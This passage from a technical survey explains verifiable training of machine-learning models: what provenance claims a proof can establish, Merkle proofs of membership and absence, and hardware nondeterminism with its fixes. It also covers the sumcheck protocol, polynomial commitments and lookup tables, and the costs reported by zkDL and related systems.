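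Omitting other parts of the state leaves smaller gaps. Without the position in the data, the developer could use (1, 2) twice and never use (2, 3). The weight would end at 0.38, and both batches would still come from the committed dataset. Without the random-number state, the developer could try many random choices at each step and keep the one with the most convenient result. If the learning rate follows a schedule, omitting the step number would let the developer apply any rate on the schedule at any step.

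### Claims that go by the name of provenance

People use the word "provenance" for several different claims about a run. Each needs its own conditions in the proof, and in the toy run a breach of any one of them changes the final weight from 0.72:

| Claim | What the proof must establish | A run that breaks the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The run used these records | The batches contain them | Uses (1, 2) twice: 0.38 |
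| The run did not use this record | All batches come from the committed data, which do not include it | Adds a step on (3, 1): 0.372 |
| The run used the data in this order | The sampling rule and the state fix each batch | Reverses the order: 0.74 |
| The run had these settings | The transition rule takes its values from the committed settings | Uses a step size of 0.2: 1.28 |
| The run started from this base model | The starting commitment matches the published model | Starts at w = 1: 1.26 |

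The final weight alone cannot settle any of these claims. A single step on the example (1, 7.2) also leads from 0 to 0.72.

A Merkle root fixes only the order in which the developer stored the data, and the order in which training uses the data also depends on the random seed. The starting commitment shows which weights the run began with, but not where they came from. For example, a developer could use only licensed text to fine-tune (further train) a base model that another developer had trained on pirated books.

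Some proofs with "training" in their name support none of these claims. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a model executed each training step from audits that certify some property of the training or its result. The "proof of training" in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is such an audit. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then picks some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. A model with w = 0.72 would get the same score whether its developer trained it on the two declared examples or on (1, 7.2).

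### Membership and non-membership

A Merkle proof shows that a record belongs to the committed data, but not that the run used it, since training may have stopped before reaching it. A claim of use must therefore also tie the record to a batch.

An ordinary Merkle tree offers no short way to prove that a record is absent. One solution is to sort the records by their hashes before building the tree. Suppose the hashes, shortened here to small numbers, are 3, 7, 12 and 20. To show that 9 is absent, the developer opens 7 and 12 with Merkle proofs that place them second and third. Since 7 and 12 are neighbors, a sorted list cannot contain 9. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) describes this use of two neighboring records. The method fails if the developer did not sort the list. If the order were 3, 7, 12, 9, the same two openings would wrongly indicate that 9 is absent.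 A proof of training therefore also has to check that every neighboring pair is in order.

In a sparse Merkle tree, every possible hash has its own leaf, and nearly all leaves are empty. To prove that a record is absent, the developer opens the leaf for its hash and shows that the leaf is empty, as in the identity system of *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025). With 256-bit hashes, the path has 256 levels, so a simple version of the proof is 8 kilobytes long.

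Opening two neighbors in a sorted list also reveals something about them. *Zk-SNARK for String Match* (2025) notes that plain Merkle trees cannot directly prove absence in zero knowledge, and points to a more elaborate construction, the zero-knowledge set, that can. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) combines zero-knowledge sets with a proof of training. In Sharma's example, a bank suspects that a company trained a credit model on stolen customer records, but is not allowed to hand over the records to prove it. The bank publishes a commitment to its records, and an auditor can then learn which of the company's training samples are among them without seeing either dataset.

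The membership check takes about 4.5 milliseconds and 20 kilobytes per sample. In tests on public credit-card data, the system identified every sample from the bank's set and wrongly flagged none. It handles only linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than neural networks. Proving one training step took up to about three seconds.

Sharma also identifies a serious gap between the training proof and the membership check. The first uses a commitment to the columns of the data table, one per feature, and the second uses a commitment to the rows, one per customer. Nothing proves that the two commitments are to the same data, so a company could train on stolen records and submit clean ones for the membership check. A sorted tree creates the same problem for a neural network, because training needs the data in one order and the proof of absence needs it in another. A developer who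 builds two trees has to prove that they contain the same records.

A proof that the run did not use a record also has to rule out other ways for data to get in, such as being written into the training program itself. If the toy rule ended in "+ 0.5", each step would add 0.5 to the weight regardless of the examples. Liu and Sharma require the update program to be short so that a trainer cannot hide much data in it.

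Even a sound proof of absence covers only the exact record. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) asks whether "The wand was drawn by Harry Potter" counts as training data if the dataset contains "Harry Potter drew his wand". The two sentences have unrelated hashes, so a developer could truthfully prove that the dataset lacks one of them while training on the other. For the same reason, a developer who changed one comma in a book before training on it could prove that the original file is absent.

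Liu and Sharma reduce this problem by hashing every run of, for example, 32 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words). A verifier who has a passage of at least that length can hash it and look for a match, regardless of how the developer divided the text into records. This check still misses paraphrases and copies with one token changed in every 32.

The alternative is to test the finished model for signs that it has seen a text. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) finds that such tests confuse a record with its near-copies, so a positive result does not prove that a developer used that particular record. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) points out that a negative result does not prove that a record was not used, and offers a separate statistical test for ruling out whole datasets.

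### What a data root leaves open

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) builds a data tree in which each leaf is a hash of a sample's identifier, label and files, so changing a single label changes the root. This protects against later changes, but if a label is already wrong when the developer computes the root, the root commits to the wrong label.

The same is true of the right to use the data. Sharma observes that a company can commit to stolen records and produce a valid proof of training on them. Earlier work mostly leaves this problem out. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) follows the existing literature in assuming that the committed dataset is authentic, and it excludes attacks in which the developer chooses or forges the dataset.

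A developer can prove some things about the committed data by running a further computation on it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose running a public classifier on a random sample of the records, inside the proof, to show that it flags less than a stated share of them. The verifier then has to trust the classifier to identify harmful or forbidden records correctly. Allen and colleagues describe a more general system, ZkAudit, in which the developer first proves the training and auditors can later request any computation on the committed data.

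Computation on the data alone cannot show that their owner gave permission, so the proof also needs outside evidence, such as the owner's digital signature on each record. Balan and colleagues check signatures in the first stage of their framework, but find that the next stage, which turns raw files into training data, is not yet fully verifiable. A signature on the original photo or article no longer matches once the developer has cropped the photo or split the article into tokens, so the developer would have to prove that conversion too.

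### A chain of checkpoints without proofs

Developers can record a run much more cheaply by linking hashes of its checkpoints. For the toy run, with H for the hash function, the chain is

c₀ = H(0), c₁ = H(c₀, 0.2), c₂ = H(c₁, 0.72)

Anyone who holds c₂ can tell if the developer later changes one of the three weights. But the developer could have recorded 0, 0.2 and 5 from the start, and all the links would still match because the hash function accepts any number. Adding the batch and the step size to each entry does not help, because the developer would then only be claiming that a step of 0.1 on (2, 3) leads from 0.2 to 5. A checker has to do the arithmetic to discover that this is false. The developer's signature would show who made the record, but not whether the arithmetic is right.

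Such a chain is like a list of block headers that nobody has checked for proof of work. It stops the developer from changing the account once a dispute has begun, and it gives a later checker exact states to recompute from. Liu and Sharma's system keeps a signed chain like this and checks the updates by re-running a random sample of them, 1 percent in their main tests. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues similarly call their own commitment "a signed declaration of intent" unless a proof ties it to real computation.

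### Verifiable Fine-Tuning

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that binds the data, a policy for their use and every update into one proof. To keep the proof small, the system uses LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, LoRA of rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

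The public inputs are the data root, a hash of the starting weights and a hash of a manifest. The manifest lists the data sources and licenses, the preprocessing code, the sampling rule, the optimizer settings and the permitted approximation errors. Each leaf of the data tree contains an example with its source, license and preprocessing. The policy can limit how many examples of each kind the run uses in an epoch, normally one pass through the data. In the experiments, the limits included 600 medical and 900 financial examples. The proof counts the examples of each kind and compares the totals with the limits, without revealing which examples the run used.

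Batches can be public or private. In public mode, the developer publishes the random seed and the verifier can recompute every batch. In private mode, the developer proves in zero knowledge that each example is under the data root, which adds 6.4 percent to the proving time. Private mode also prevents outsiders from repeating the run from the published seed.

Akgül and colleagues report these costs for sequences of 2,048 tokens. They made and combined the proofs on a server with up to four graphics processors, and checked them on a laptop:

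| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Proving one step, rank 8 | 16.8 seconds |
| Proving one step, rank 16 | 31.2 seconds |
| Size of one step's proof | 220 kilobytes |
| Combining 10,000 step proofs | 8.7 minutes |
| Size of the final proof | 4.1 megabytes |
| Checking the final proof | 181 milliseconds |

Proving 10,000 steps one after another, at 16.8 seconds each, would take almost 47 hours, so combining the proofs is a small part of the total. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 2.2 percent higher than with ordinary fine-tuning at rank 8 and 2.9 percent higher at rank 16. When the researchers changed the learning rate or another optimizer setting partway through a run, the proof failed immediately.

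These figures are hard to apply to other models because the paper does not name the base model or give its size. Its formal statement requires that some values for the optimizer memory satisfy the update equations, but it does not fix the initial values. Unless the training program sets those to zero, a dishonest developer could use the momentum trick at the first step. The paper also defines a state's fingerprint in two ways, once as a hash of the weights and once as a hash that includes the previous fingerprint. A customer who has only the released model can recompute only the first.

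The proof also accepts any update within a set tolerance of the exact result. Small errors in the same direction can add up over 10,000 steps, even if each one is within the tolerance. Akgül and colleagues argue that a developer cannot exploit the tolerance because the proof enforces it at every step, but that does not stop the errors from accumulating.

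## Making each training step repeatable, or recording what varied

The transition rule S′ = F(S, B) holds only if the same state and batch always produce the same new state. On real hardware they often don't, even when two runs share their code, data and random seed. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same networks on three types of NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU), using the same software version and the library's deterministic settings. Runs on the same type of GPU matched exactly, but each type produced a different model. The differences start in the last digits of a few numbers, which is enough to make the models' hashes differ.

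### Why the order of additions matters

Most training uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100 million, neighboring numbers in this format are 8 apart, so 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000. The result of a sum therefore depends on how the computer groups it:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

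(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Both results follow the standard for floating-point arithmetic, which specifies how to round each addition but not which addition comes first.

Training consists largely of computing long sums. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms, and the gradient for a batch is a sum over its examples. A GPU splits each sum among many small processors and combines their partial results, so the order of addition depends on how it splits the work.

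The order of additions can change even between runs on one machine. This happens in attention, the operation by which a language model relates each token to the others. During the backward pass, which computes the gradients, many processors add their contributions to the same stored number, each as soon as it finishes. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, repeated one backward pass ten times on identical inputs. The largest deviation in the gradient averaged 0.00024 when every token could attend to every other, and 0.00049 when each could attend only to earlier tokens, as in most language models.

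GPUs that share a run must also sum their gradients. The communication library picks a method for this based on message size, the number of GPUs and the shape of the network. Other software times several versions of an operation and uses the fastest, which may differ next time. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that splitting a model with 8 billion parameters across four GPUs instead of two changed some of its predicted tokens before any training. In a 4-bit number format, 18 times as many predictions changed as in the usual 16-bit one.

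### Different chips and faulty chips

Fixing the order on one machine doesn't guarantee the same result on another. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) calls a computation deterministic if it gives the same bits every time on one machine, and reproducible if it also does so on different hardware. The paper gives several reasons why reproducibility is harder to achieve. Some programs compute a × b + c in a single instruction that rounds once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 comes to 0.0088 with one rounding and 0.01 with two. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, whereas NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same seed also gives different random sequences on different platforms, because their random-number generators differ.

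Two NVIDIA GPUs can return different results for the same sum of four products. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) multiplied the list (65504, 1, −65504, 1) by the list (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001), entry by entry, and added the products. The exact answer is 0.002. An A100 returned 0.0020 and an L40S returned 0. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) notes that NVIDIA, in its documentation for cuDNN, its library of neural-network operations, does not guarantee identical bits across chip designs for any routine.

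Chips occasionally compute a wrong result without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one such error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. Training a 405-billion-parameter model takes around ten million GPU-hours, so a run would contain roughly 100 to 1,000 of these errors. In a run of 100,000 steps, they could affect up to 1% of the steps.

### Replaying a step and proving it

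An auditor who replays a training step compares the new result with the record, so an honest step has to give the same result both times. A proof only has to show that the recorded step satisfies a stated relation. It remains valid even if a second run satisfies the same relation with a different result.

If the developer's GPU added 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000 from the earlier example and recorded a sum of 1, an auditor whose GPU gives 0 cannot tell from the mismatch whether the developer cheated. A proof could instead require that the result come from adding the three numbers in some order, with correct rounding after each addition. The developer supplies the order as a hidden input and proves that both additions are right. A result of 0 or 1 can pass, but 2 cannot because no order produces it.

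Random choices can enter the proof in the same way. If training switches off random parts of the network, the developer can supply the list of those parts and prove that the step used it. The developer could then pick a convenient list, so a stricter rule would require the list to be derived from a committed seed. Donaghy and colleagues use a random-number generator that suits this rule. It computes the number at position i directly from the seed and i, so one step can be proved without computing all the earlier random numbers.

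Recording the order of additions is harder because a GPU does not keep track of when each processor adds its result. The developer would have to log the order during training or search for it afterwards. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid this by specifying the order in the training specification and making the GPUs follow it.

Their design also needs repeatable steps because the developer stores the weights but recomputes a step's other values when an auditor asks for a proof. The recomputed values must match hashes that the developer published during the run. For a 405-billion-parameter model, the hashed values amount to about 35 gigabytes per step, even with only 2,048 tokens in the batch. Storing them for 100,000 steps would take 3.5 petabytes.

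The developer can recompute a step on the same type of GPU and divide the work in the same way, so the results don't have to match across manufacturers. But the rule in the proof has to describe that GPU's arithmetic exactly, and NVIDIA discloses only part of how its matrix units round and in what order they add. Badash and colleagues worked out the rest from test inputs. To learn whether the hardware adds a group of terms separately, they ran it once with large values that cancel in that group and tiny values in the other terms, then again with the group set to zero. If the two results are the same, the hardware must have added up the group before combining it with the rest.

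They used such tests to build a simulator that runs on an ordinary processor. It reproduced products of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices bit for bit, for three GPU designs and three number formats. The method covers only matrix products, so the order of sums across GPUs and in attention's backward pass must still be fixed or recorded.

Silent hardware errors are a problem for proofs as well as replays. A step with an error breaks the rule, so an honest developer cannot prove it and has to find the error and repeat the step. Letting the developer declare exceptions would solve this, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that an attacker could disguise deliberate changes as hardware errors. They list telling the two apart as an open problem.

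### What repeatability costs

The methods in use differ in where their results match and how much they slow training. The slowdowns below are only roughly comparable, because each team measured against its own baseline.

| Method | Where results match | Added cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic kernels | Same type of GPU, same division of work | 1.6 to 8.2 percent more time per step | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
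| Exact sums of 4-bit numbers | NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, different divisions of work | 11.8 to 60.5 percent more time per step with larger inputs | Rhyner and colleagues |
| Logged rounding decisions | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | 20 to 40 percent more time for the developer, 30 to 70 percent for the auditor | Srivastava and colleagues |
| Fixed order of operations everywhere | NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | 5.2 to 6.8 times the training time | Donaghy and colleagues |
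| Error tolerance | Results need only be close | 14.3 percent more computation, including spot checks | *OVIG* |

Deterministic kernels are GPU programs that make the processors add their partial results in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the overhead of these kernels while training a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100 GPUs. The overhead was 1.6 percent with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9 percent with 4,096 and 8.2 percent with 8,192. Most of it came from attention's backward pass, which takes 23 to 82 percent longer in deterministic mode. Matrix products added about 0.8 percent, and communication between the GPUs added almost nothing.

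Attention slows down because processors that have finished must wait their turn to add their results. Qiang and colleagues found that this waiting cuts the throughput of the backward pass by up to 37.9 percent in FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for attention. They shortened the waits by changing the order of the work. With three processors and three blocks of the gradient, the first processor handles the blocks in the order 1, 2, 3; the second in the order 2, 3, 1; and the third in the order 3, 1, 2. No two processors then need the same block at the same time, and every block still receives its contributions in a fixed order.

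Such schedules made the backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast as the old deterministic version, and whole layers about 5 percent faster on average. But with sequences of 16,384 tokens and no restriction on which tokens can attend to which, the rotating schedule was slightly slower than the old one because the processors spent too long signaling to one another.

Tensor parallelism splits each matrix product across several GPUs in one machine, which add up their partial results in every layer. No fast deterministic method for this exists yet. When Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested the fast method for these additions, it stopped being deterministic above 128 megabytes. The two settings that remained deterministic lost 64 and 89 percent of the bandwidth. The researchers estimate that the faster of these could add 6 to 10 percent to the time for each step, but they expect that the GPUs could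 hide much of the delay by computing while they wait. They have not measured this in a full training run. They propose a kernel written for a fixed group of eight GPUs.

### The same bits on different hardware

An outside auditor may not have the developer's type of GPU. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepOps, a library of common neural-network operations that does arithmetic in the same order on every GPU it supports. Each entry in a matrix product is a separate sum. RepOps computes different entries in parallel but adds the terms of each entry one after another.

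This made training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters 67 percent slower on an A100 and 374 percent slower on a T4, which has less memory. The slowdown was greatest for small matrices because they have fewer entries to compute in parallel. The first version worked on only one GPU at a time and only in 32-bit arithmetic.

Donaghy and colleagues extended RepOps to a cluster of 48 H100s and used it to train OPEN-1B, a 1.6-billion-parameter language model, on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can repeat one of its training steps on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU or an Apple computer and expect exactly the same bits. They also had to fix the data order, because ordinary data loaders produce different batches when the number of GPUs changes. OPEN-1B's loader defines one sequence of text blocks for the whole run, then assigns the blocks to however many GPUs are available.

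The training took 27.8 days. The same machines would have needed about four days at the speed the team measured for ordinary PyTorch, the standard training library. Some of the difference came from hashing the full training state, which took about six seconds per step. Adding gradients across machines in a fixed order took 13 percent longer than usual with two machines, but three and a half times as long with six.

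The slowdown is much larger than the 67 percent that Arun and colleagues measured on an A100, probably because the baseline was faster. Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with ordinary software in 32-bit arithmetic, while Donaghy and colleagues compared it with an optimized program that uses the GPU's fast 16-bit matrix units. When RepOps also ran in 16-bit arithmetic on one machine, it was 12 times slower than that program.

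### Sums without rounding

The order of additions doesn't matter if none of them needs rounding. Integer sums need no rounding as long as they stay within range. In 32-bit integers, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 is 1 however the computer groups the terms.

Proof systems also need exact arithmetic. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that all the provers it measured convert a model to integers or to fixed-point numbers, like the hundredths in the toy run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that if the original training used floating point, the proof is about a different computation from the one that took place. The proved computation's final weights would generally not match the released model's. The developer therefore has to train in the proof's arithmetic from the start or use a proof system that reproduces floating-point rounding.

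OPEN-1B shows that training largely in integers is possible at a moderate scale. It uses 8-bit integers for its large matrix products and 16-bit floating point elsewhere. Donaghy and colleagues trained the same design entirely in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. The two models' final losses differed by about 0.2, or a factor of 1.2 in perplexity.

Rhyner and colleagues found a way to compute exact sums with a floating-point format. In MXFP4, a 4-bit format, a number can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign, and each block of 32 numbers shares a scale that is a power of two. If all the scales are equal, every product of two such numbers is a multiple of 0.25, and the largest, 36, is 144 of these units. A 32-bit floating-point number can hold any whole number of units below 2²⁴, about 16.8 million, so up to 116,508 products can be added in any order without rounding. Unequal scales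 reduce this limit. If one matrix has a block with a scale 1,024 times as large as the smallest, the sum is guaranteed to be exact for only 113 products of the largest size.

The CertiSum system quickly checks whether a result is certain to be exact, and recomputes it with a slower exact method if not. In a test run, 24 binary digits were enough for 99.2 percent of the matrix-product results. Two hundred training steps of an 8-billion-parameter model gave identical bits on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. With smaller inputs, the overhead reached 77.3 percent of the time for a step. With larger inputs, the exact version of 4-bit training still ran up to 1.24 times as fast as 16-bit training, because ordinary 4-bit training is already fast.

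### Logging the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues let the hardware differ and record only what an auditor needs to correct the differences. The developer computes in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds to 32 bits after each layer. Two GPUs usually differ only in digits that the rounding removes, but sometimes their results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, when rounding to three decimal places, the developer's 0.1234999 becomes 0.123, but the auditor's 0.1235001 becomes 0.124. If the developer has logged "down", the auditor can round down too, and both continue from the same number.

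The auditor should not copy the developer's logged rounding direction for every result. If the developer gets 0.1229999 and the auditor gets 0.1230001, both round to 0.123, but the developer rounds up and the auditor rounds down. Copying "up" would give the auditor 0.124. The developer therefore logs a direction only for results close enough to a rounding boundary, and marks all other entries for the auditor to ignore.

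With this method, the team exactly repeated the training of an image model with 23 million parameters and the fine-tuning of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million, on every pairing of three GPU types. The logs for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per step of 512 tokens, or some 43 gigabytes for one pass over its 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. An auditor needed only 20 to 25 of the logged decisions per step, but the developer could not tell in advance which ones.

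Arun and colleagues object that hardware differences are not guaranteed to stay within the digits that the rounding removes. The log also lets a developer who knows the auditor's hardware choose either direction wherever the two GPUs round differently. Twenty such places in a step give 2²⁰ possible results, more than a million. Srivastava and colleagues argue that none of these is likely to contain a chosen backdoor, because all come from the correct data and settings. They found that the models differ less from each other than models trained on the same data in different orders. They leave open what a developer could achieve by searching among the possible results.

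A proof could use the log as a hidden input. The proof's rule would accept either of the two nearest values when the unrounded result is close to a rounding boundary, and only the nearest value otherwise.

### Accepting a small error

The auditor can also accept any result that is close enough. Suppose that the tolerance for each weight is one millionth per step. A dishonest developer can add a millionth to a weight at every step, and after a million steps the weight is off by

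1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1

This is a very large change in a model whose weights are mostly well below 1, and the developer can choose its direction separately for each weight. The checks don't detect the change, because each one starts from the weights the developer recorded for the previous step.

Unintentional rounding errors do much less damage because they point in both directions and mostly cancel. A million random errors of one millionth typically add up to about √1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, also limits deliberate drift. If each step shrinks the weights by one part in 100,000, the offset cannot grow beyond 0.1, because at that size the shrinkage cancels the millionth added at each step. These figures ignore how a changed weight affects later gradients, which can make the offset larger or smaller.

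*OVIG* sets its tolerance by running the declared training on different GPUs before the real run and measuring how far the gradients differ. It compares gradients because the optimizer can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. It also sets limits for the whole distribution of differences, since an average could hide a large change to a few numbers.

With fixed training settings, fewer than 0.5 percent of honest results failed the test. At a 0.5 percent failure rate, an honest developer who faces independent checks on 100 intervals would still have a 39 percent chance of failing at least one. A looser boundary would reduce false alarms but leave more room for cheating.

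The test caught every case of skipped data, outdated gradients, lower precision and altered inputs that the researchers tried. They also tested an attacker who knew the boundary and kept all changes within it, and this attacker never changed the model's behavior as intended. That result covers only the attacks they tried, and they don't claim that the design detects every deviation inside the boundary. They also exclude attacks on the optimizer's memory, such as the momentum trick.

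A proof that checks the exact rounding of every operation needs no tolerance, so a developer cannot add a millionth to a weight at each step. But if the rule leaves the order of additions open, the developer can choose orders whose rounding errors all move a weight in the same direction. Fixing the order in the rule prevents this.

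## Proving one training step and what it costs

A training step consists of a forward pass to compute the loss, a backward pass, and the optimizer's update. To prove a step, the prover has to express all three as equations that a verifier can check with little work. Even a very small layer contains most of the operations involved.

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs. It multiplies the inputs X by the weights W to get Z, then applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are (−2, 1) for the first output and (1, 2) for the second. For the inputs (1, 3), Z is (−2 × 1 + 1 × 3, 1 × 1 + 2 × 3) = (1, 7). A batch of two examples gives:

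| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs X | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Z = XW | (−1, 3) | (1, 7) |
| Outputs after ReLU | (0, 3) | (1, 7) |
| Gradient at the outputs | (4, 2) | (2, −2) |
| Gradient at Z | (0, 2) | (2, −2) |

The gradient at the outputs comes from the later layers during the backward pass. ReLU turned example A's −1 into zero, so a small change in the −1 does not affect the loss, and its gradient is 0 instead of 4.

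To find the gradient for a weight, the program multiplies the weight's input by the gradient at its output and sums the products over the batch. For the weight between the second input and the first output, this is 1 × 0 + 3 × 2 = 6. The gradients are (2, 6) for the first output's weights and (0, −4) for the second's. With a learning rate of 0.5, the new weights are (−3, −2) and (1, 4).

Multiplying X by the gradient at Z gives the weight gradients, and multiplying the gradient at Z by the weights gives the gradient for the previous layer. With these two extra matrix products, a full training step needs about three times as much computation as a forward pass. The optimizer adds only a few operations per weight, though Adam, a common choice for language models, also requires a square root and a division.

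### Checking a matrix product with sumcheck

The prover could prove every multiplication in Z = XW separately, but the sumcheck protocol needs far less work. After the prover has committed to X, W and Z, the verifier picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3. The number 2 gives the multipliers 1 − 2 = −1 for example A and 2 for example B. The number 3 gives −2 for the first output and 3 for the second. With these multipliers, each matrix shrinks:

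- X becomes −1 × (1, 1) + 2 × (1, 3) = (1, 5).
- W becomes −2 × (−2, 1) + 3 × (1, 2) = (7, 4).
- Z becomes −1 × (−1, 3) + 2 × (1, 7) = (3, 11), and then −2 × 3 + 3 × 11 = 27.

If Z is correct, 1 × 7 + 5 × 4 must equal 27, which it does. This one sum replaces the four sums in the original product.

Sumcheck lets the verifier check the sum without adding up its terms. The numbers 1 and 5 are the values of 1 + 4t at t = 0 and t = 1, and 7 and 4 are the values of 7 − 3t at the same points. The prover multiplies the two expressions and sends the result:

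p(t) = (1 + 4t)(7 − 3t) = 7 + 25t − 12t²

The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = 7 + 20 = 27. It then picks a random t, say 2, and computes p(2) = 9. Finally, it checks that the two original expressions multiply to 9 at t = 2. Their values are 9 and 1, so they do.

Suppose the prover had committed to 8 instead of 7 as the last entry of Z. The combined value would be 33 instead of 27, and p would fail the first check. The prover could instead send 7 + 31t − 12t², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 33. But at t = 2 this polynomial gives 21, while the committed X and W still give 9. It differs from p by 6t, so the two match only at t = 0.

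Each round halves both lists of numbers, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) describes the general protocol, which reduces a claim about the sum of 2ᴺ values of a polynomial to a claim about its value at one random point. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) formalizes, for a computer to check, the theorem that a false sum passes with probability at most the number of variables times the polynomial's degree, divided by the number of values in the arithmetic. Modulo 101, the small example would have a bound of 1 × 2 / 101, or about 2 percent. Many provers for large models use primes of about 256 bits, which makes the chance of a false sum passing negligible.

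The prover saves work because it needs to read each matrix entry only a few times. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in the ordinary way takes 69 billion multiplications, but the two matrices and their product have only 50 million entries in total.

### Commitments to weights and activations

At the end of the sumcheck, the verifier needs the values 9 and 1, which depend on every entry of X and W. A Merkle tree lets the prover open single entries, but it provides no short proof of a value that combines all of them. Provers therefore use polynomial commitments, which let them open a random combination of the committed numbers and prove it is correct.

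Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, the first proof system for training deep neural networks, use a scheme called Hyrax. It is built on elliptic curves, a type of mathematical group in which raising an element to a power is easy but finding the power from the result is infeasible. With g and h as fixed elements of the group, the commitment to a row (a, b) is gᵃhᵇ, multiplied by a random factor that hides the row. Leaving that factor out, example A's inputs give g¹h¹ and example B's give g¹h³. Anyone can then compute

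(g¹h¹)⁻¹ × (g¹h³)² = g¹h⁵

which is the commitment to (1, 5), the combined row from the sumcheck. The verifier computes it from the two published commitments, so the prover cannot substitute another row.

Hyrax arranges a long list of numbers in a square and commits to each row. Committing to 10 million weights this way takes about 3,200 group elements. The prover must also commit to the activations (the values passed between layers) and gradients.

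A large enough quantum computer could break elliptic-curve commitments, which matters for records meant to last. Hash-based commitments, like those in STARKs, are believed to be safe. Xia, Xu and Wang, in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, compared the two on one block of a transformer, the standard design for language models. With hash-based commitments, proving time fell from about 14 seconds to 9.3 and checking time from about 6 seconds to 2.4, but the proof grew from about 0.9 megabytes to 6.6. The two versions also used different primes, so the commitments may not account for the whole difference.

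### Lookup tables for non-linear functions

ReLU and the exponentials and square roots in a transformer aren't sums or products, so the prover and verifier agree on a table of all valid input-output pairs for these functions. The prover then shows that every pair it used is in the table.

The verifier first turns each pair into one number by multiplying the output by a random number and adding the input. If the random number is 10, the four correct ReLU pairs in the example become −1, 33, 11 and 77. A false pair with input −1 and output 1 becomes 9, which is not in the table.

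The prover also commits to a count of how often it used each table entry. Suppose the table contains 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the prover used 1 once and 3 twice. The verifier picks another random number, β, and compares two sums. One adds 1/(β + s) for every number s that the prover used, and the other adds 1/(β + t) for every table entry t, multiplied by its count. For β = 1, they are

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1 and 1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = 1

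If the prover used a number outside the table, no set of counts would make the sums equal for more than a few values of β. Both sides are long sums, so the prover can use sumcheck for them too.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses lookup tables with 65,536 entries, but the inputs to softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, cover a much larger range. Because e⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ = e⁻ᵃ × e⁻ᵇ, the prover can split an input into parts, look up the exponential for each part, and multiply the results. For example, 200,000 can be split into 3 × 65,536 and 3,392. *zkLoRA* splits each softmax input into five parts.

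### zkDL: full updates of a ten-million-parameter network

Sun and colleagues handle ReLU without a table. For each number in Z, the prover supplies its absolute value and a sign bit, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Three equations then cover both passes:

- Z = absolute value × (2 × sign bit − 1)
- output = absolute value × sign bit
- gradient at Z = gradient at the output × sign bit

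In example A, the −1 has an absolute value of 1 and a sign bit of 0. The equations then give Z = −1, an output of 0 and a gradient of 4 × 0 = 0, as before. The proof must also check that the absolute value is not negative. Otherwise the prover could use −3 with a sign bit of 0, which gives Z = 3 but an output of 0. Sun and colleagues combine the three equations into one by multiplying them by different powers of a random number.

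This approach requires the prover to commit to the values on both sides of every ReLU. The prover can then prove the operations in any order, even though training had to perform them one after another. zkDL therefore stacks matrix products of the same shape, from different layers and even different training steps, and proves them together. Stacking 1,024 products adds only ten rounds to the sumcheck. According to Sun and colleagues, Hyrax commitments grow with the square root of the amount of data, so one commitment to the whole stack is 32 times smaller than 1,024 separate ones combined.

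In tests, zkDL took less than a second on a GPU to prove a complete update, in which every weight could change, to an eight-layer network with just over 10 million parameters. The network was trained on small photographs in batches of 64. The proof hides the weights and data, but the verifier must know the network's structure and the training procedure, including the learning rate and number of steps.

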